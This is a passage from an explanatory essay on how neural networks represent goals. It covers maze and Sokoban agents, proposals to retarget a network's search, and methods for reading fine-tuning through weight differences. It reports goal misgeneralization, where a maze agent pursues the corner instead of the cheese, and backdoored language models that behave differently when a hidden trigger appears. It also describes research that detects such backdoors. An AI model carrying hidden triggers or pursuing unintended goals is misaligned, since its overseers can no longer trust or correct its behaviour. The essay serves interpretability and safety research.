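| 6 | 0.24 | 25 °C | 2.4 | 19.1 °C |

No weight stores this ratio, and no activation has to equal it. The input here is the actual temperature, and the output is the rate of heating, which in the first row is about 1.1 degrees an hour once the room has settled.

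A different network could take a dial setting *r* as a second input and compute 0.3*r* − 0.3*x*, which would make *r* a reference signal. Training makes such a signal necessary only if the target varies between examples, because some activation then has to change with it. If the target is 20 °C in every training example, the neuron with one input is good enough.

### Position, active goal and preference

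An activation related to a goal might encode an object's position, the currently active goal, or a lasting preference for that goal. These are easy to confuse because changing any of them can change where an agent goes.

Suppose a network guides an agent through a maze containing cheese. It scores the cheese as 10 − *c* and the top-right corner as 12 − *k*, where *c* and *k* are the agent's distances in steps from the cheese and the corner. The agent heads for whichever scores higher. If the corner is 8 steps away, it scores 4. The agent then heads for the cheese if it is 3 steps away, with a score of 7, but for the corner if the cheese is 9 steps away, with a score of 1.

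Here *c* is an activation that carries a position, and the comparison of the two scores shows which goal is active. The preference is in the weights, namely the constants 10 and 12 and the rates at which the scores fall with distance. If researchers overwrite a *c* of 9 with a 3, the agent turns from the corner to the cheese. This changes only the agent's information about where the cheese is, though the researchers might think they had found its desire for cheese. A network that avoided cheese would need the same information.

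The preference is the rule that picks a goal in every maze. Because the rule is the same in each maze, the network can keep it in its weights. Finding the active goal in one maze doesn't reveal this rule. Even if we know that the cheese has the higher score there, we don't know how near the corner would have to be for the network to choose it instead.

Researchers can therefore misread what they find inside a network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that attempts to detect goals from a network's internal states depend on what those states mean. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating the syntactic and semantic properties of goal representations, a distinction borrowed from linguistics and logic.

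### A network trained to find cheese

The maze in this example is a simplified version of a real one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network receives an image of a maze and outputs the probability of each move. During training it earned a reward when the agent reached the cheese, which was always within the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner. When researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a network stays competent in new conditions but pursues something its designers didn't intend.

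Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner at a *decision square*, where the paths diverge. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when these distances were short. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

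They also suggested, on thin evidence, that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese seemed to matter even after they allowed for the number of steps, which is all an efficient agent would care about. But removing that distance lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7%, while removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers it to 75.9%. In similar networks trained with the cheese in other regions, the estimated effect of the straight-line distance was sometimes zero and once reversed.

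It's also unclear how many goals these results imply. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* asks how to tell whether a system is pursuing one goal or another, more detailed one. The network might have separate goals for cheese and for the corner, or a single goal of reaching places that resemble those where it found cheese in training.

### Finding and editing the cheese signal

Mini and colleagues then examined the network's activations. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 rows and 16 columns that correspond to regions of the maze. They looked at the channels for mazes with cheese in different places and found 11 whose activations tracked the cheese's location.

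The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the network's choice at the decision square. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also seem to carry other information, since otherwise the 11% should have been close to zero.

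Next, the researchers set a single activation in one of these channels, channel 55, to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations at that stage unchanged. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The researchers measured the effect as the geometric mean of the agent's probability, at each step, of following the direct path to the chosen square, so that long paths don't score lower just for being long. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this mean was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

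The control was weaker than one might infer from these figures. With an average probability of 0.647 per step, the agent has only a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly on a ten-step path, and with 0.695 it has a 2.6% chance, though it may stray and come back. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner, although they raised the probability of reaching a square at every distance.

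Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues inferred that mechanisms outside the 11 channels also help the network seek cheese.

### A new target or a false reading?

Mini and colleagues describe their edits as retargeting the network, but in control terms the edits may be closer to a false sensor reading than to a change of set point. This is an inference from their results, and they did not set out to test it. If someone holds ice against a thermostat's sensor, the furnace will heat a warm room even though the dial hasn't moved. Similarly, the edited activation may indicate cheese where there is none, and the network may respond as it normally would to cheese there.

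The edited network responded much as it does to real cheese. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese near its usual training location, the agent went there. It often ignored activations from a maze with cheese far from that location, as it often ignores real cheese in such places.

A second kind of edit gives similar evidence. The researchers recorded the activations for a maze with the cheese and without it, while the agent was at the start, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to seek the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. At the starting square, this result is guaranteed by arithmetic:

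with cheese − (with cheese − without cheese) = without cheese.

The effect of subtracting the vector is a real finding at other squares, though it was absent in a few mazes. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector didn't make the agent seek cheese more. If the vector represented how strongly the agent prefers cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is, and adding it should have some effect unless the preference was already at its maximum.

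The best argument against the false-sensor reading is that the cheese's position can itself be a reference signal. If the controlled variable is the agent's own position, the network acts to make that position match the cheese's. Channel 55 then carries the desired position, which a researcher can read and set.

The one-neuron controller also shows that a false reading and a new target can be identical. If its sensor reads 5 degrees too low, its output becomes

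6 − 0.3(*x* − 5) = 7.5 − 0.3*x*,

which is the controller in the third row of the table, with a target of 25 °C. From that neuron's output alone, nobody could tell a faulty sensor from a higher target.

In the maze, a network that seeks cheese will follow it to a new place without any adjustment. The edit to channel 55 specifies one place, so a researcher has to redo it for each new destination. A changed preference would apply in every maze. The network might, for example, avoid cheese or seek a different object wherever it was. Channel 55 may therefore carry a reference signal for where to go in a particular maze, while the preference for cheese is somewhere else in the network.

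Another result fits the false-sensor reading less well. Mini and colleagues made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version in which a path led to the extreme top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner. They hypothesized that it raises the "priority" of going there, which would make it a signal about the active goal rather than about a position. But the vector might only indicate that a path to the corner is open. Also, if the vector raised a priority, subtracting it should have made the agent less likely to go to the corner, and it did not.

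### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Two research groups studied networks with the same design, which carry activations from one move to the next. The networks learned from rewards, without a built-in model of the game.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used *linear probes*, simple formulas trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. From the activations at a square, the probes could predict whether the agent would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction. The predictions for all the squares formed a plan, which usually connected boxes to targets.

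To find out whether the network used the plan, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then edited the activations to indicate that it would avoid the short route and start along the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. Edits to the agent's own route succeeded in 90.1% to 98.8% of attempts, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's route in 56.2% to 80.6%. Edits based on untrained probes succeeded at most about a third of the time. Every successful attempt ended with all the boxes on targets, so the edits changed the plan but not the goal.

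Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. In something close to a release test, they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped, and it usually formed a better plan and followed it. In one nearly empty level, they guided the agent for four steps. When they stopped, it worked out a shorter route from where it was instead of returning to its earlier plan. This suggests that the network has a stable preference for short solutions and works out new plans to suit it.

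Like other release tests, this one doesn't show what causes a return. Taufeeque and colleagues add that they edited the activations only at the current square of the agent, box or target. The rest of the old plan was still in the network and may have contributed to the change of course.

They also looked for an activation that represented the value of each possible plan, but didn't find one. A probe could predict the network's own estimate of its future reward almost perfectly. They think the probe probably did this by counting the squares the agent was going to cross, which almost determines the reward.

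### A preference for short routes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later came closer to locating a preference. They read the plan directly from individual channels, without training a probe, and identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying it. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

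The researchers knew what the channels meant, so they could also interpret the weights between them. Small grids of weights, called *kernels*, extend a path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Other weights make competing routes suppress each other, so the route with the stronger activation wins. The weights that continue a path in a straight line are larger than those that turn it, so the network tends to plan straight paths and turns them mainly at obstacles.

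Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's activations for a longer route were no weaker than those for a shorter one, even though the network lost 0.1 points for every move in training. It usually chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the completed route then suppresses the longer one.

They tested this explanation in a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. When they started the network with both routes planned except for two squares each, it chose the longer one. When they left three squares to plan on the longer route and two on the shorter one, it chose the shorter one. The network thus seems to choose whichever route it can finish planning first, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one.

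This is one of the clearest examples of a preference located in weights. The preference for shorter routes follows from how fast the kernels extend a path. No activation represents that preference, just as no part of a Watt governor represents the engine's target speed. The test used one specially prepared level and one network, although four other separately trained networks had similar kernels.

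The same study shows why reading activations alone can mislead. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, which measures how good each action is. They conclude that the network's learned values differ from its training reward, since these activations ignore route length. But the kernels still favour short routes, so a researcher who looked only at the activations could conclude that the network was indifferent to length, which its behaviour contradicts.

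Changing the kernels can also make planning stronger without changing its goal. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the network's plans by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, when before it had failed on any wider than 15. This resembles doubling both numbers in the one-neuron controller, which strengthens the correction but leaves the target unchanged. As with the governor, too much strength can cause instability. Larger factors sometimes left the network stuck on a wrong path while other activations changed chaotically.

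Sokoban may be a poor place to look for an activation that represents the active goal, because the goal is always to put the boxes on the targets. The survival game Craftax has many goals, but *Searching for Goals*, a blog post about an agent that plays it, reports that probes for the agent's goals did no better on its activations than on the raw observations.

Researchers have begun to look in language models for structures like the positions and plans in the maze and Sokoban networks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes that recover a language-model agent's representation of its surroundings and its plans during a navigation task. If a prompt names the destination, the model's activations have to carry that information, much as *r* carries the dial setting in the two-input controller. The tendency to go where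 the prompt directs can stay in the weights, because it doesn't have to change between prompts.

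## Can a network's goal be redirected when no activation holds it?

Developers may want to change a trained network's goal because they specified the wrong one, because the network learned a different one, as the maze network did, or because they changed their minds. They can always train the network further. *Retargeting* would be more direct, because they would edit the network's internals so that it pursued a different goal with the same abilities. This is easy to imagine if the network has the equivalent of a thermostat's dial, but it may be more like a Watt governor, which an operator can redirect only by altering the machine.

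### The proposal to retarget the search

John Wentworth made a much-discussed proposal of this kind in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), a post on a forum for AI safety researchers. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, and alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Wentworth had noticed that people who proposed complicated alignment schemes often said the schemes would work much better with good interpretability tools. He argued that with very good tools, developers could skip the schemes and set a network's goal themselves.

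Wentworth assumes that the network has an internal concept that would make a good target, such as what the user intends, or *corrigibility*, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction. This would follow from some version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which says that the structure of the world leads different learners to similar concepts. He also assumes that the network contains a general search process, which he defines in a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), as a process that takes in any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for achieving it. A route planner is a narrow example, since it accepts any start and destination on its map.

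Given both assumptions, developers would find the concept they want as a target, find the search process, and point the search at the concept, either by rewiring the network or by setting the search's input. In control terms, the goal given to a search process is a reference signal, so the proposal is to find that signal and change it.

Wentworth claims that this would completely solve the *inner alignment* problem, which is to make a network's actual goal match the one its developers tried to train. The maze network failed at this in a small way when it headed for the corner. The proposal doesn't solve *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing a goal that is safe to pursue, so Wentworth wouldn't want to try it on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

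He also expected that developers would probably have to write their target in terms of the network's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made. He guessed that user intention would be easier to express this way than human values. Developers would also have to repeat the edit throughout training, because the network might otherwise become dangerous before they edited it.

### Would a network learn to search?

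Wentworth gives two main reasons to expect a general search process. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and one procedure that handles many goals takes less space than a separate procedure for each. Search is also more useful if it can call itself. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, but only if its search procedure accepts different destinations. In a comment, Thane Ruthenis added that an agent in the real world keeps meeting situations it can't have memorised a response to.

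Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that the systems people should worry about would probably not work this way. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he described general search as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only fairly weak arguments in its favour. He also pointed to the amount of computation it needs. A network that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the selection happens as it comes up with them, and a new goal for choosing among them may not change much. For example, if all ten plans lead to the cheese, the agent will go there whichever one it chooses.

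Wentworth answered that search need not mean generating complete plans and comparing them. In his follow-up, he describes someone planning a grocery trip. They first look for a free slot in their calendar, because time is the tightest constraint, and settle the other details later.

The follow-up partly persuaded Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training does not select for search. But Vendrov held that the advantage of a search that calls itself applies only to recurrent networks, which feed their activations back in, and not to transformers, the design behind most current language models. He also rejected the argument from compactness because he thought that standard training favours small weights, not short programs, and that researchers could shrink models like GPT-3 only about twofold before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short programs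 might be much the same thing, but he had not yet published the mathematics.

Some of this disagreement came from the word "search". *Searching for Search*, another post from 2022, said it was unclear what search is and which algorithms networks learn. The planning in the Sokoban networks is now a concrete example, and those networks are recurrent, as Vendrov would have predicted. But their goal never changes, so they offer little chance to test retargeting.

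### Shortcuts that serve only one goal

Even a network that does search may be hard to redirect, because efficient search depends on *heuristics*, shortcuts for deciding where to look. Shah raised this problem for A\*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. For each square it could explore next, A\* adds the number of steps taken so far to a heuristic, an estimate of the steps remaining, then explores the square with the lowest total.

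An agent stands at the centre of an open room of 21 by 21 squares. During training, the goal was always at the middle of the right-hand wall, ten steps away. A developer now changes the goal to the middle of the left-hand wall. The table compares three programs. The first two search using estimates of each square's distance from the goal. The first calculates these estimates from the goal's position by counting the steps across and up, while the second uses memorised distances from the old goal. The third has memorised the same distances but doesn't search, and always steps to the neighbouring square with the lowest number.

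| Program | Old goal | New goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search with calculated distances | explores 11 squares | explores 11 squares |
| Search with memorised distances | explores 11 squares | explores at least 291 squares |
| Memorised distances without search | arrives in 10 steps | never arrives |

All three send the agent along the same path until the goal changes. The search with memorised distances still succeeds after the change, but it has to explore about two thirds of the room first.

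Wentworth expected networks to learn heuristics more like the calculated distances, which work for any goal. One way to produce such heuristics is *relaxation*, which means ignoring some constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a guide to the real one. If you ignore a maze's walls, the shortest route to any goal is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a useful estimate wherever the goal is. He added in the follow-up that heuristics tend to depend on the environment and not on the goal. For example, checking the calendar first helps someone short of time, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday.

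Mark Xu thought the best heuristics would be specific to one goal. His example was Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone wanted Stockfish to collect as many pawns as possible instead, they could keep the search but not those heuristics. Its endgame table, which stores precomputed results for positions with few pieces, would be useless too. Xu thought that finding good heuristics for the new goal would probably take a separate learning process, and that equally good ones might not exist.

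Wentworth agreed that training favours specialised heuristics on most tasks, but replied that most of the danger comes from general systems, not specialised ones. Another commenter expected retargeted systems to pursue human values inefficiently but well enough, if developers could retarget all the systems that mattered. Xu feared that retargeted systems would lose to competitors, because he expected the gap between them to be much larger than tenfold. He compared it to having only an older machine-learning method when a rival has the one that trains modern networks.

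Xu's objection shows that a retargeted network might lose much of its ability, which retargeting was meant to preserve. It doesn't show that retargeting would fail, since the search with memorised distances still reached its new goal. How much ability the network would lose depends on its mix of general and specialised heuristics, which nobody in the discussion had measured. A further comment suggested that the tools could be useful even if retargeting fails, because developers could read a network's target, stop training if the target was bad, change the training and start again.

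### Jobs and the people who do them

Wentworth's favourite evidence that a general search process can exist comes from humans. His follow-up lists tasks an acquaintance called Benito had to do for work, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting a website's moderation policies and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Benito did most of them only once, so he can't have had heuristics for each.

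Shah asked whether someone who understood an adult's brain and could edit it could easily retarget that person's search process. He expected not. Wentworth thought it would basically be possible, but that the result would be very unlike a normal human. He said most people act mainly on stored habits and seldom use their search process, whereas the edited person would pursue one target single-mindedly.

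Shah then pointed out that some part of the person must decide where to point the search. He asked whether the proposal was to replace that part with a fixed concept. If the system still worked after that, he wondered why training wouldn't already have put a fixed concept of reward there. Wentworth answered that developers should change only the "outermost call", the search that starts all the others. A system whose outermost target was user intention could still set itself smaller targets, such as finding a file or booking a room. Shah agreed that the proposal might well work on such a system, but he still expected real systems to rely more on heuristics tuned to their training.

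Benito's jobs show that people accept temporary targets, but the proposal needs stronger evidence than that. Presumably he shipped the books because he wanted to do his job well. A new errand would have changed his active goal, but not the preference that made him accept errands. So the ease with which people take on tasks is good evidence for a search process with an input, but little evidence about whether anyone could find and edit the target of the outermost search.

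### An agent that switches between two keys

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, a progress report from August 2024, describes an early attempt to find a goal in a small network. The agent, trained by reward (reinforcement learning, or RL), moves around a 4-by-4 grid with three keys and a drifting obstacle. Training alternated between two kinds of phase, each lasting 15 rounds. In one, the agent earned a reward of nearly 1 for picking up the purple key and 0.1 for any other key. In the other, the blue key earned the high reward.

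After an initial period, the agent's average reward usually reached 0.9 to 0.95 by the end of each phase, whichever key colour was rewarded. The agent had needed longer than one phase to learn either task from scratch, so something useful for both tasks must have survived each switch. Ten separate training runs gave similar results, apart from some temporary lapses. The report speculates that the network represented its goal in a separate part, and describes a plan, not yet started, to find that part and edit it so that the agent would collect keys of a colour it had never trained on.

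Nothing the agent sees during play shows which colour is currently rewarded, so the difference between seeking blue and seeking purple must come from weights that training changes in each phase. Fast switching suggests that the two versions share most of what they have learned, such as how to avoid the obstacle and walk to a key. It doesn't show that the remaining difference is in one small part of the network, or that a researcher could work out the setting for a new colour.

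### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

Thomas Bush, first author on the Sokoban study that edited plans, tested Wentworth's idea more directly in 2025. The post *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports the same study as *Searching for Goals*, whose probes the previous section mentioned. It covers one small agent and was written during a training programme for safety researchers. Bush calls the research preliminary.

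Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. The player earns rewards for a long series of achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Bush chose the game because it has no single final goal and because different tasks call on the same abilities, such as fighting and navigation. Those conditions should favour a planning ability that the agent could apply to many goals. Bush trained the agent, a transformer with about 5 million weights, for a billion steps of play.

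He first looked for the active goal in the agent's activations. He trained linear probes to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes that used only the raw observation, because the situation often makes the next step obvious. If an agent with the right pickaxe is standing beside coal, an onlooker can predict what it will do without looking inside it.

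Bush concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The probes alone don't quite establish this, because the observation was such a good predictor that the activations could hardly improve on it. The agent might also represent its goal in a form a linear probe can't detect, or represent goals Bush did not test for. His next experiment is stronger evidence. He used the patterns the probes had learned to push the agent's activations towards other goals, and the agent did not pursue them. Similar edits to the Sokoban networks had changed their plans.

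### Copying a few weights

Bush then tried changing the weights by fine-tuning copies of the agent for 50 million steps each, with twelve different rewards. Four were given only for killing one kind of creature: cows, snails, zombies or skeletons. Four were for gathering coal, iron, stone or wood, two were for making torches or arrows, and two were for placing stone on water or on lava. A heavy penalty discouraged changes to the weights during this training.

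For each reward, he ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied only the most-changed ones into the original agent. He measured the result over 1,000 games. Copying somewhere between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned agent on the new reward.

Three further results suggest that these weights are related to the tasks. When Bush repeated the fine-tuning five times with the same reward, many of the same weights were among the most changed each time, which would almost never happen by chance. Similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, also changed many of the same weights. When he copied in the weights for two tasks at once, averaging any that the tasks shared, the agent mostly pursued both.

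The small number of changed weights doesn't mean that the agent's goal was stored in them. Fine-tuning penalized changes, which favored leaving most weights alone, so the small number is partly a result of the method. A small edit can also move a target that no single part contains, as changing *b* alone does in the one-neuron controller of the previous section.

Bush thinks the copied weights are more likely to strengthen immediate associations than to belong to a circuit that evaluates how well each action serves a goal. He compares these associations to shards, the context-dependent influences in shard theory. Fine-tuning on coal may have strengthened habits that already led the agent to coal. He describes the agent as having partly retargetable reflexes, with no sign of long-range reasoning that a developer could redirect toward a new goal.

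The choice of rewards makes the two explanations hard to separate. Every rewarded action was already useful in the normal game, so the agent probably had habits for all of them. A reward for something pointless, such as walking in circles around a cow, would have been a harder test. Bush also found no common set of goal weights that he could adjust to give the agent any goal he chose. Each task had its own set, which he could find only by fine-tuning the agent on that task.

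Unlike Wentworth's proposal, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) treats retargetability as a property of a training process, not of the network it produces. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player can end up with a ghost worth 10, a cherry worth 5 or an apple worth 0. A player who maximises value goes to the ghost and dies. Swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry makes the player go to the cherry instead, so this decision process is retargetable from the ghost to the fruit. A process that always picks the ghost, whatever the values, is not retargetable.

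By this standard, Bush's training process was retargetable, because changing the reward changed what the agent did. Wentworth's proposal is stricter because it requires a way to give the finished network a new goal without training it on that goal.

### A writable target, many weights or no target at all

If a network has a writable target, meaning an activation that the rest of the network uses as the goal whatever its value, retargeting works much as Wentworth described. In the earlier two-input controller, for example, changing the dial setting moves the target without affecting the loop gain. The developer still has to check that the activation represents a goal rather than a fact about the world. The same doubt arose about the cheese signal in the maze network.

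A user can give a language-model agent a new task in the prompt, but this doesn't show that the agent has a writable goal. Such tasks are like Benito's errands, since the tendency to follow prompts can stay in the weights. Bush suggests that language-model agents might be easier to retarget than his own agent, because they are trained on so much text that they may have learned goals about anything a developer could want. This is a conjecture, and an agent with many learned goals wouldn't necessarily have one place to write them. To test the proposal on such an agent, researchers would have to overwrite a goal inside it without changing the prompt, then see whether it made competent plans for the new goal. Probes that recover an agent's surroundings and plans, like those in the 2026 navigation study, would help them check the plans.

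In other networks, developers may be able to change the target only by editing many weights. They can still redirect such a network, but each new goal needs its own edit, which they may have to find by training. In Bush's experiment, finding the edits required a separate reward for each task, and any mistake in a reward would have carried over into the copied weights. If developers have to train the network for each new goal, the proposal loses much of its advantage over ordinary training. Editing the weights can also change more than the target. In the one-neuron controller, lowering *w* raises the target but weakens the correction.

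Finally, a network may have no separable target, which would leave nothing for the proposal to redirect. Its apparent goal would then be an observer's summary of many reflexes, as "about 37 °C" was for the person with separate thresholds for shivering and sweating. Lowering the sweating threshold cooled that person in a 27 °C room, but it would have done nothing in a 17 °C room, where only shivering was active. Likewise, editing one of a network's reflexes could seem to change its goal in every situation a developer tried, but have no effect in others. Wentworth suggests that such a network might also be less dangerous, if dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search. But Shah expected that even the systems people should worry about would probably lack one. If he is right, the lack of a retargetable search is not evidence that a network is safe.

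Bush's results don't show whether the Craftax agent has a target spread over many weights or only a collection of reflexes. Testing the copied weights in unfamiliar conditions could help. If the coal-gathering weights led the agent to coal even when the usual cues were missing and its habits pulled it elsewhere, they would be acting like a target. If the agent gathered more coal only where it would have gathered some anyway, Bush had probably strengthened a reflex.

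## Which methods find or edit a target in a network's weights?

When no activation holds a network's target, researchers have to look for it in the weights. They can compare the weights before and after training that changed the network's behavior, or try to split the weights of one finished network into parts with separate functions. Most of this research concerns language models, which predict text one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

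### Subtracting one network from another

List all the weights of a network as *θ*_base and, in the same order, all the weights of a fine-tuned copy as *θ*_tuned. Their difference is

*τ* = *θ*_tuned − *θ*_base.

Ilharco and colleagues proposed this difference in 2022 under the name *task vector*. As *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) explains, the idea treats each task as a direction in the space of possible weights, and developers can scale or combine such directions without full retraining. The edited network has the weights

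*θ*_base + *λτ*.

With *λ* at 0 this is the original network, and with *λ* at 1 it is the fine-tuned one. A larger *λ* exaggerates what fine-tuning taught, and a negative *λ* pushes the other way. For two tasks, developers can add both vectors:

*θ*_base + *λ*₁*τ*₁ + *λ*₂*τ*₂.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, credit Ilharco and colleagues with showing that such arithmetic can strengthen or suppress a capability. They also cite a study in which researchers transferred instruction-following from one model to another with the same architecture by adding the weight changes from the first model's training to the second model's weights.

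A task vector describes a change in the target, not the target itself. If fine-tuning raised the one-neuron controller's target from 20 to 25 °C by changing *b* from 6 to 7.5, the task vector would be 1.5 for *b* and 0 for *w*. Its effect depends on the network it is added to. Adding it to a controller with both weights doubled would raise the target by only 2.5 °C.

Researchers may not need the whole vector. They can use

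*θ*_base + *mτ*,

where *m* is 1 for each weight they copy and 0 for the rest. If a few ones are enough to transfer a skill, they have located a sparse set of weights that separates a network with the skill from one without it. The weight copying in the Craftax agent was an experiment of this kind. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* reports that later work on task vectors also found fine-tuning to modify a small, interpretable subset of parameters. But the unchanged weights may do most of the work.

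### Reading what fine-tuning taught

A task vector for a language model has millions or billions of entries, so researchers look for its main directions. The weights between two layers form a matrix, which turns one list of activations into another. If fine-tuning adds a matrix with rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (2, 4, 0) to a small weight matrix, then for the input activations (3, 1, 5), the change adds (5, 0, 10) to the output.

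All nine numbers come from two shorter lists. The *read direction* is (1, 2, 0), and the activations match it with strength 1×3 + 2×1 + 0×5 = 5. The *write direction* is (1, 0, 2), and the change adds 5 times this list to the output. A matrix built from one read direction and one write direction has *rank one*. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and a standard procedure called singular value decomposition finds such a sum and orders its terms by size.

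Zhong and Raghunathan applied this procedure to the difference between fine-tuned language models and their originals. They took the 20 largest write directions from each of two matrices in every layer, then recorded how closely the model's activations aligned with each direction on ordinary text. They flagged any input whose alignment fell outside the usual range.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the alarm on *backdoored* models, which behave normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger. Across nine kinds of backdoor, it caught 93% to 100% of triggered cases, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. Its results varied more on three models trained to forget a subject, where it caught 36% to 95% of questions about that subject. In publicly released models, the main directions pointed to training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. One of these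 models, OLMo, has published training data, so they could look for the relevant examples there.

A direction is more useful if a researcher can put it into words. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) did this for CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When CLIP was fine-tuned on pictures of flowers, the strongest directions in the difference between its old and new weights corresponded to phrases such as "alpine flowers". For other datasets too, most directions fitted the subject of the fine-tuning, although the paper used a language model to judge this.

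Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran a stricter test with backdoors they had planted themselves. They translated each direction into tokens by estimating how a small push along it, at that layer, would change the model's final output on average. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten tokens included one that named the hidden behaviour. If a backdoor made a model talk about whales, for example, "whale" should rank near the top.

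For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls exposed some false successes. One method had seemed to find the triggers, but it ranked them just as high in the control models, which had learned to detect the trigger but not to change their answers in response. Without controls, a researcher can easily mistake the effects of fine-tuning for evidence of a backdoor.

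Comparing weights was not always necessary. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts and ranks tokens by how often fine-tuning raised their scores most. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this worked as well as any other method they tried on the unmodified backdoors.

All these comparisons need both the original model and the modified one. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their procedure on a fine-tuned model's weights alone, without subtracting the original, and detection ranged from perfect to nearly random. Petrowitsch and colleagues needed the original model too, and their score requires a target word chosen in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

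For a network trained from scratch, like the maze network, the only earlier weights to subtract are the random starting weights. The difference contains everything the network has learned, with its goal mixed in among its abilities. If a model already had a goal before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning didn't change it, the goal won't appear in the difference.

### Splitting one network into parts

*Parameter decomposition* needs only one trained network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The relevant weights may lie in several layers, but removing that knowledge should make no difference on an input unrelated to the sky.

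They therefore look for components that meet three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The first requirement ties the components to the real network. Without the other two, a researcher could call the whole network one component.

The *attribution-based* method starts with a set of candidate components, each as large as the network. For every input, it estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones and runs the network on those alone. Training then adjusts the components until the selected ones reproduce the original output. In three small artificial networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One network computed more functions than it had neurons,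 and another spread its computations over several layers.

The method needed as much memory for each component as for the whole network. It was also fragile. Researchers had to guess beforehand how many components an input would need, and the method estimated each component's contribution from the effect of tiny changes, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing the component.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems five months later. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one *subcomponents*:

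*W* = *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + …

Each *V* is a read direction and each *U* is a write direction. The method can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it separate computations that share the same neurons.

A second set of small networks learns to predict a number *g* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input, which says how much the output depends on it. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

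*g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

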